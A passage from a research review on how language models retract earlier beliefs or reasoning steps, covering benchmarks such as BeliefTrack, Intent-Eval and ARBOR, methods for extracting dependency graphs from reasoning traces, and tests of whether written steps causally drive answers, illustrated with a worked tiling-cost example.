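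| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

The instructions told the model to re-evaluate every candidate after a correction and to restore any that the old evidence had wrongly excluded. Following these steps should have prevented failed updates, but failed updates became slightly more common. Explaining the procedure was evidently not enough. The model also had more trouble with corrections that came longer after the wrong evidence.

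Reinforcement learning reduced failures by 70.9% on average across two models. The reward for each answer was

|P ∩ O| / |P ∪ O|,

where P is the model's list and O is the correct one. It falls when the model keeps something it should have dropped and also when it drops something it should have kept. Most of the rewards described earlier lack this second penalty. If a program graded the hall example in this way, the correct set after the withdrawal of S1 would be S3, S4 and S6. A model that kept all six steps would score 3/6, one that kept only S3 and S4 would score 2/3, and one that discarded everything would score zero.

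When Xu and colleagues gave no partial credit and rewarded only an exactly correct list, Qwen3.5-9B failed 22% of updates on the rule puzzle instead of 8%, and Qwen2.5-7B failed 20% instead of 2%.

The gains from training on each puzzle carried over to the other, and to irrelevant remarks, which the training never included. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed. This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn selective retraction as a general skill. But both puzzles have a short, fixed list of candidates and a program that can give the right answer, and an ordinary trace has neither. The model also doesn't have to recognise a correction in BeliefTrack, because the message identifies it as one.

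Xu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures by stopping the model partway and asking it to rank all the candidates. Candidates that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom, which suggests that the withdrawn evidence still counted against them. But sometimes the model ranked a correct candidate first and then left it off its list, so the ranking reflected the correction but the list did not.

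### Proposals that a user takes back

In BeliefTrack, someone states false evidence and later corrects it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Intent-Eval to test a milder case, in which a user suggests a change to a task and then decides against it. The task is unchanged, so the model should carry on as before.

In one problem, the model has to work out what a chef pays for 4 bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound. The user reveals these facts over several messages. The user gives the number of bags, then suggests 2 bags instead. After the model replies, the user either rejects or accepts the suggestion. The right answer is $300 if the user rejects it and $150 if the user accepts it.

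The benchmark contains 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and calls to software tools. Chen and colleagues ran each task in several forms to find out how much harm the proposal itself does. One form replaces the proposal and the decision with two questions about the number of bags, which keeps the conversation just as long without suggesting a change. Others put the whole task in a single message. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

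| What the model reads | In one message | Over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | 91.73% | 55.43% |
| The original task with neutral questions | Not tested | 51.00% |
| A change proposed and rejected | 84.21% | 47.37% |
| A change proposed and accepted | 85.11% | 49.88% |
| The revised task, stated directly | 90.85% | Not tested |

The largest loss by far comes from spreading the task over several turns, which is unrelated to retraction. A rejected proposal lowers accuracy by a further 8.06 points and an accepted one by 5.55. Neutral questions lower it by 4.43 points, so just over half of the loss after a rejection might come from the interruption. The remaining 3.63 points are a better estimate of the harm done by a rejected idea. The revised tasks are not much harder than the originals, since the models did almost as well on them when a single message stated each task directly.

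Accuracy still fell by 7.52 points when the proposal and its rejection came in the same message, where the model could not calculate anything from the rejected figure before learning that it did not apply. So a model can go wrong because of a figure it has read but drawn no conclusions from. In the longer conversations, earlier replies and the cached states of later text could also carry the figure forward.

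The average also hides large differences between models. Calculated from the results for each domain, the loss after a rejected proposal ranges from 18.6 points for Qwen3-8B to 2.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.9 points and GPT-5.6-Luna lost 9.2. Two of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, did better after a rejected proposal than after neutral questions, so the rejected idea did them no measurable harm beyond the interruption. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026.

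Chen and colleagues examined ten models' errors on tasks that a model solved in the uninterrupted conversation but failed after a proposal. After rejections, 446 of 748 such errors (59.63%) contained the rejected content. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna had to calculate how much more one person earns than another when each completes 20 tasks, at $0.80 and $0.50 a task. The user suggested $0.90 for the first person and then rejected that figure. The model under-retracted by using $0.90 anyway, and answered $8 instead of $6.

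After acceptances, 30.97% of the new errors contained the requirement that the user had replaced, which is also under-retraction. Both rates were higher in mathematics, at 67.70% and 47.94%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse earlier calculations without updating them. The automatic check searched the whole response, including explanations, so it would also have counted an answer that mentioned the rejected figure only to dismiss it. The errors without such content may not involve retraction, since a model can fail a second attempt by chance.

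Repeated changes of mind reduced accuracy more. After four proposals and four rejections, the accuracy of four models had fallen by 20.77 points on average, compared with 8.13 after the same number of neutral exchanges. When the user asked neutral questions after the decision, accuracy fell slightly further instead of recovering.

Chen and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with training. They used two copies of the same model. One was given only the final version of the task, without the rejected or replaced requirements. The other was given the whole conversation and wrote an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the first copy. This raised average accuracy across four models from 40.31% to 51.12%, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reached 47.39%.

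The models probably did not learn to retract better. Training raised their accuracy after a rejected proposal from 31.46% to 38.57%, slightly below the 39.13% from ordinary fine-tuning. It raised their accuracy in uninterrupted conversations by more, from 46.10% to 59.42%. The models therefore improved at multi-turn tasks, but a rejected proposal lowered their accuracy by 20.9 points, up from 14.6 before training.

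When a user withdraws something, they announce it, name what is affected and have the authority to decide, so the model has no reason to question it and the Success postulate clearly applies. A model that corrects itself has to find the error first, and may be wrong about it. It also usually withdraws a conclusion that it worked out and then built on, whereas the number of bags was a requirement that someone else supplied. Intent-Eval therefore tests an easier task in most respects. But a model might find its own retraction easier to follow because it has just written out the reasons for it, so we can't assume the drops would be the same size in reasoning traces.

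### Rejected and viable branches in a model's own trace

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a model's own withdrawals. It analyses 11,718 traces of Qwen3-8B solving logic puzzles about the occupants of a row of houses (ZebraLogic), planning problems (PlanBench) and the 24 Game, where the aim is to make 24 from four numbers by arithmetic.

ARBOR turns each trace into a tree. Another language model labels each step by what it does, such as deriving a result, opening a hypothesis, checking something or rejecting it. A program then applies these labels in order. A derivation adds a node below the result it depends on, a hypothesis opens a new branch, and a rejection closes a branch and everything below it. Because the problems are formal, the program can also calculate whether a correct solution is still reachable from any node. The program can therefore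 check whether the model was right to reject a branch and whether it later kept to that decision.

Two of the eleven faults that ARBOR detects correspond to the two retraction errors. In what Li and colleagues call Derive-after-Prune, the model under-retracts by drawing a conclusion from a hypothesis it has already rejected. In one ZebraLogic trace, the model ruled out house 1 for the person who likes cruises, because that person's favourite flower was carnations and the flower in house 1 was lilies. About 40 steps later, it listed house 1 as a possibility for the same person. In a False Rejection, the model rejects, for a false reason, a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution. This is over-retraction, though the model gives up an open possibility rather than an established conclusion.

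| | Derive-after-Prune (under-retraction) | False Rejection (over-retraction) |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with at least one case | 56% | 30% |
| Cases per 100 steps, ZebraLogic | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Cases per 100 steps, 24 Game | 2.62 | 0.05 |
| Cases per 100 steps, PlanBench | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Share of all tokens in the faulty steps | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Typical share of the trace affected afterwards | 0.4% | 37.5% |
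| Odds of a wrong answer, relative to similar traces without the fault | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Odds of running out of tokens, on the same comparison | 1.42 | 1.00 |

Under-retraction was common but brief. The model usually returned to the rejected branch without any sign that it was reopening the question, in 84% of cases on ZebraLogic and 97% in the 24 Game. In the 24 Game, the rejection was typically 79 steps back, so the model may have lost track of it. The model seldom built much on the rejected branch, and few of these conclusions reached the final answer. Attempts with under-retraction were more likely to run out of tokens. They also had lower odds of a wrong answer, but that association disappears when attempts at the same problem are compared, so it doesn't show that under-retraction helps.

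In the 24 Game, the model should never have closed 22% of the branches it re-entered. Returning to those branches looked like under-retraction, but it corrected an earlier over-retraction. A program that permanently blocked every rejected branch would have prevented these corrections.

Over-retraction was rarer in two of the three tasks, but the model seldom undid it. It returned to a wrongly rejected branch in 21% of cases on ZebraLogic, 18% in the 24 Game and 1.5% on PlanBench. It returned far more often when it had drifted away from a good branch without rejecting it (43%, 71% and 22% respectively), so it seems to have treated an explicit rejection as final.

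The 37.5% in the table may overstate how wasteful False Rejection is. It includes everything the model wrote before returning to the branch, or up to the end of the trace if it never returned. Much of that could be useful work on another route to the answer, since many 24 Game and planning problems have several solutions. That would also explain why a False Rejection did not raise the odds of a wrong answer.

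Wrong answers mostly occurred alongside steps the model should have withdrawn but didn't. Li and colleagues found that results that contradicted the model's own earlier work nearly tripled the odds of a wrong answer. In the 24 Game, 65% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones relied on such a result. On every task, the model's next check of the result caught the error in fewer than a third of cases, and often the model didn't check at all.

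Larger models made fewer retraction errors. The rates of Derive-after-Prune and False Rejection both fell by about half between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, Derive-after-Prune fell by about another fifth, but the change in False Rejection was too uncertain to tell whether it rose or fell. ARBOR has been developed only for Qwen3 models, and its labels are imperfect. Four researchers reviewed a set of them and confirmed 64% of the steps flagged as repetition, a group that includes Derive-after-Prune, and 8 of 11 flagged false rejections and false verdicts.

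ARBOR also bears on the common practice of penalising words such as "alternatively" to make models reason more steadily, on the theory that these words mark a premature change of approach. Half of the switches that this method flagged left a branch from which no correct solution was reachable, so leaving it was justified. The share was between 47% and 58% on each of the three tasks. The program identified these branches as dead ends, but the model may not have recognised them, so some of the justified switches could have been lucky. Even so, penalising the words would discourage good withdrawals about as often as bad ones.

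## Can the dependencies in a model's reasoning be recorded accurately?

A truth maintenance system will keep or retract the wrong conclusions if its justifications, the records of what each conclusion depends on, are wrong. A language model's prose doesn't come with these records, so someone has to infer the dependencies from the text or ask the model to report them, and either method can introduce errors.

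### Stated, logical and causal dependence

Suppose the trace for the hall contains "£618 in all, so the job is under budget". The wording presents the budget verdict, S6, as depending on the total. S6 doesn't logically need the total, because the quote alone would be enough. Neither the wording nor the logic shows what caused the model to write S6. It may have compared £618 with £700, relied on the quote, or concluded early on that the job was affordable, in which case it would have written S6 whatever the total was.

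A program needs the logical links to decide what to withdraw, and it usually has to infer them from the links the model states. The causal links matter afterwards, when the model has to stop relying on the withdrawn claim.

### Turning a trace into a graph

Extraction normally begins by cutting the trace into steps. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a step. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also splits sentences that do two jobs, such as giving a value for x and then proposing to check it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler program that cuts at words such as "therefore" and "however" and merges very short fragments. On one model's traces, the program's boundaries agreed with GPT-5 Mini's 91.5% of the time.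 Where the cuts fall matters for retraction because a program that works on whole steps cannot withdraw only part of a step.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) has a language model name the premises of each step, defined as earlier steps that are together enough to verify it and are all needed to do so. The paper compares asking for all of a step's premises in one query with asking about each earlier step separately, which takes 4,950 queries for a trace of 100 steps. On one set of solutions, asking separately raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of actual premises it found) from 94% to 99%, but lowered its precision (the share of listed steps that were actual premises) from 89% to 75%.

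The prompt in *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) asks only for direct premises and the smallest sufficient set, and separates real support from background and repetition. It also tests each link by whether the later step would become unjustified without the earlier one. Like Spohn's definition of a reason, this test fails when a step has two supports that are each sufficient, so neither the total nor the quote would count as a premise of S6. Asking for a smallest sufficient set avoids this failure, but S6 has two such sets and the graph keeps only one. ReasoningFlow partly addresses this with a special link between steps that reach the same conclusion independently.

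### How accurate the extracted links are

In Mukherjee and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o identified the premises in solutions to competition mathematics problems with 69% precision and 90% recall. For every 100 true premises, it found 90 and added about 40 false ones. Mukherjee and colleagues wanted high recall because a verifier that lacks a premise may be unable to confirm a sound step. The solutions came from Llama 3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model.

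Dependencies are harder to record in long reasoning traces. One model in ReasoningFlow averaged 456 steps on AIME problems. People can still record them consistently. Pairs of annotators working separately scored 0.92 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best language model had an F1 of only 0.65 against the annotators' links (F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1). A link counted as correct only if it also had the right label out of 14. The score rose to 0.87 when annotators edited the model's links instead of starting from scratch, but people who edit a draft may leave doubtful links unchanged.

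*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested nine models on factual questions that take two to four steps, each with a correct graph of how the steps depend on one another. The models linked the steps with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.99 when given the steps and their answers, but recovered only 34–89% of the links when they also had to work out the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, did best on both tasks, but its recovery rate fell from 92% on two-step questions to 81% on four-step ones. A common error was to replace a correct link with a shortcut, often straight to the final answer. If the shortcut skips a step that later proves wrong, a model relying on the recorded links will keep an answer it should retract.

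Extraction has probably improved since. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash turn the same solutions into graphs, and each pair of graphs agreed with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.95. All three models used the same prompt and may share the same mistakes, so their agreement measures consistency, not accuracy.

A logic solver can catch some of the errors. Chen and colleagues translate a step and its listed premises into formulas, and the solver Z3 checks whether the step follows. If it doesn't, and the translation is right, either the step is wrong or a premise is missing. The check won't catch an unneeded premise, because adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid. A program could find unneeded premises by leaving out each premise in turn and checking again. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction,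 Wrong Steps?*, instead discard links that too few sampled traces support, but this could also discard a true link that belongs to only one line of working.

### What a wrong link does to the hall example

Suppose the program misses the link from S1, the area, to S2, the cost of the tiles. When the model withdraws the area of 170, the program finds nothing that depends on it and leaves the £510 tile cost in place. The £618 total depends on the area only through S2, so the program leaves that in place too, and the one missing link causes two cases of under-retraction.

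Now suppose the program has that link but adds a false one from the area to S3, the perimeter, perhaps because the two calculations are next to each other and use the same measurements. Withdrawing the 170 then also removes the 54 m, and therefore the £108 for skirting, which is called over-retraction.

The effects reverse when the mistake concerns an alternative support, such as the quote.

| Mistake in the record | What happens when the model withdraws S1 | Type of error |
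|---|---|---|
| No link from the area to the tile cost | The £510 and the £618 stay | Under-retraction |
| False link from the area to the perimeter | The 54 m and the £108 go | Over-retraction |
| The quote is missing as an alternative support for S6 | The budget verdict goes | Over-retraction |
| The quote appears as an alternative support for the £618 | The £618 stays | Under-retraction |

The longer a chain of reasoning is, the more likely a program is to miss a link in it. If the program finds each true link with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of finding all the links in a chain of five. A wrong conclusion five links from the error would then go unretracted 41% of the time.

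Whether errors in the links harm the answer depends on how the model uses the graph. Liu, Fu and Wu replaced the correct links in 446 graphs with imperfect ones from Llama-3.1-70B. The F1 score of a method that calculated its answers by following the links fell from 0.66 to 0.60, while the score of one that only showed the links to the model barely changed. Even a correct graph may add little. In a small test in *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that removes refuted claims and the claims that depend on them got 118 of 160 questions right with its graph and 117 without it.

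Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of wrong steps in reasoning models' traces had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. But this figure comes from automatically extracted graphs, and any link the extractor missed could make an error look more isolated than it was.

### When written steps carry the answer

Even a perfect record of how the steps logically depend on each other wouldn't show which steps influenced the model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this influence by changing one step in a correct solution, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They counted the error as carried forward if the model followed the changed step to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from 2024.

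| Problems | Normal accuracy | Errors carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (questions across academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy problems, the written steps seemed to have little effect on the answer, since the model usually got it right even when the steps were changed. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic, while misleading sentences did so in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K. The type of change explains little of this difference. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried fewer errors forward, and difficulty affected it less.

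Two annotators always agreed on whether the model had carried an error forward. It was much harder to tell whether a model that recovered had ignored the changed step or corrected it. The share of recoveries that a judging model classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. So a right answer doesn't show that the step had no influence.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the content of the step led to it, because any disturbance might make a model fail on a hard problem. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used a stricter test. Its models followed chains of two to six lookups among made-up words, writing down each result. The test left the text unchanged but replaced the model's activations at one step with those from a run in which that step named a different word. The step counted as load-bearing only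 if the final answer changed to the one that the different word implied.

In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed, compared with 11.3% when the researchers inserted the same activations at a random place. When they edited the text instead, 88.2% passed, so tests that rely on edited text probably overstate how much the original steps matter. The pass rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every chain length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so greater difficulty doesn't always make written steps matter more. Qwen3-1.7B apparently reached some of its right answers on long chains without using the steps it had written. Gemma may have followed bad steps on hard problems because it couldn't recover from them.

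Both experiments measured the effect of a step on the final answer. Retraction also needs to know how steps affect one another, which Liu, Zhang and Lei measured directly. For each step, they calculated the model's probabilities for the next tokens under three conditions: with all the earlier steps in view, with only the step's extracted premises, and with the problem alone. They then computed

D₁ = KL(all steps ‖ premises only), D₂ = KL(premises only ‖ problem alone),

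where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Added up over the whole solution, D₁ / (D₁ + D₂) is the share of the model's dependence on earlier text that its premises don't account for.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, this share was about 18% on the MATH benchmark, 20% on harder mathematics and 26% on factual questions, but only 3–5% for the final answer alone. The measure also responded to concealed influence. The share for the final answer on MATH rose from 3.1% to 5.0% when the researchers gave the model its original answer as an expert's opinion and told it not to mention this.

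These figures show that a graph of the stated reasons leaves out some of what affects the model. They don't mean that a fifth of the reasoning rests on hidden premises, because a step may copy its notation or phrasing from an earlier step that is unrelated to its content.

Measuring influence can't simply replace reading the text, either. Lee and colleagues hid one step at a time from a model's attention and measured how much each later step's probabilities changed. The results predicted the links in the text no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) did better by changing words in a problem's premises and observing which reasoning steps changed. With GPT-4o on 50 formal logic problems, it identified dependencies with an F1 of 0.81. That method needs steps that a program can parse, and an ordinary trace has few.

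### Asking the model for receipts

A program could avoid reconstructing the links by having the model record them as it works. *Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) studies this for knowledge graphs in which an AI agent stores facts and the conclusions it draws from them. Choudhary argues that classical retraction methods need a record that only a deterministic engine can write. A language model doesn't produce such a record by itself, and rerunning the model can't recover one because it samples its output and may choose differently each time.

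To test the second point, Choudhary had Claude Sonnet build a graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. The graph contained 24,381 items: facts, decisions that two names refer to the same thing, links that follow from these by fixed rules, and summaries. Two builds from the same abstracts differed in 29,475 items, counting everything that appeared in one build but not the other. Leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed only 6,248. Rebuilding the graph without those papers and comparing the results therefore could not separate the effect of the retractions from the normal variation between builds. A deterministic system wouldn't have this problem, but reasoning models usually sample too.

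Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, instead asks the model for a receipt whenever it creates an item. The receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, S₁, …, Sₘ, each of which the model claims is enough on its own. If D is the evidence that has to go, the item survives when

Sᵢ ∩ D = ∅ for at least one i.

This works like a label in de Kleer's system, and it can represent the two supports for S6. Cleaning the whole graph takes 1 to 21 milliseconds and requires no calls to a language model.

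The model may be wrong about which evidence it relied on, so an audit checks the receipts. It removes the withdrawn evidence and asks the model five times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion from what is left. The conclusion should stay if the model says yes at least four times and go if it says yes at most once. Two or three yeses give no verdict. Choudhary ran the audit first with the retracted papers withdrawn, then with every fact that used an unsound type of relation withdrawn. The table gives the share of receipts that agreed with the audit when it reached a verdict.

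| What the receipt supports | Retracted papers | Unsound relations |
|---|---|---|
| A decision that two names mean the same thing | 68% | 85% |
| A whole summary | 33% | 36% |
| One sentence of a summary | 100% | 88% |

The whole-summary receipts failed because of their format. The model was prompted for the evidence behind each sentence, but the system stored the replies as alternative supports for the entire summary. Evidence for one sentence could then keep the others in place after they had lost their own evidence, which is the mistake in the last row of the table for the hall. Every error on these summaries was under-retraction. The groups were small, with 7 to 29 items for the first two types, and the error rate for summaries was lower, at 41%, in ten further random retractions.

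Receipts for single sentences fixed most of this and let the system keep part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. They also led the model to write more and shorter sentences, 857 averaging 7 words compared with 181 averaging 16 before.

Before any deletions, 32.2% of test searches returned at least one item that should have been removed after the real retractions. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers, as current systems do, reduced this to 28.0%. Following the receipts reduced it to 0.8%, and also deleting every affected summary reduced it to 0.4%, with almost no loss of valid results. Writing the receipts took about a quarter of the model's output tokens during construction.

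These results somewhat weaken the paper's opening argument. A language model can apparently write a usable record if it writes each entry as it reasons and limits it to one narrow claim. Most steps in the hall example make one such claim, but a paragraph that draws several conclusions at once does not.

PolyGraph's receipts would still miss the slip in S1 because they cite only sources. The sources for the £510 are the measurements and the tile price, and both are correct. Withdrawing the 170 removes neither, so the £510 would stay. For a reasoning trace, a receipt must also cite the intermediate steps, or assumptions such as A1 (that the multiplication was right).

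The audit is also limited because it checks whether the model would still reach a conclusion, not whether the remaining evidence supports it. A model that learned a fact in training may pass the audit even when no surviving source contains that fact.

### Using a record that does not describe the model

One reply to the evidence on causal dependence is that the record is meant to control which claims the model may use, so it needn't describe the model's internal process. A scientist who loses the data behind a result has to withdraw the result, whatever first led them to believe it. Similarly, a program can bar the £510 from later steps once the area is withdrawn, without knowing how the model arrived at the figure. For this purpose, the record's logical links have to be correct, even if they differ from the causal ones.

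This reply works well for calculations and deductions, where someone can check a recorded link independently of the model. It also needs a program that controls what the model reads next, since excluding a figure from the record doesn't remove it from the model's context or from what it learned in training.

The reply fails for judgements, because logic doesn't determine what they depend on. Suppose the model recommends hiring the tiler and records two reasons, the quote and the tiler's experience, but the deciding factor was the £618 total. When the model withdraws that total, both recorded reasons still stand, so the program keeps the recommendation, even though the model might not have made it at £648. No solver can find the missing dependency, because the two recorded reasons never entailed the recommendation.
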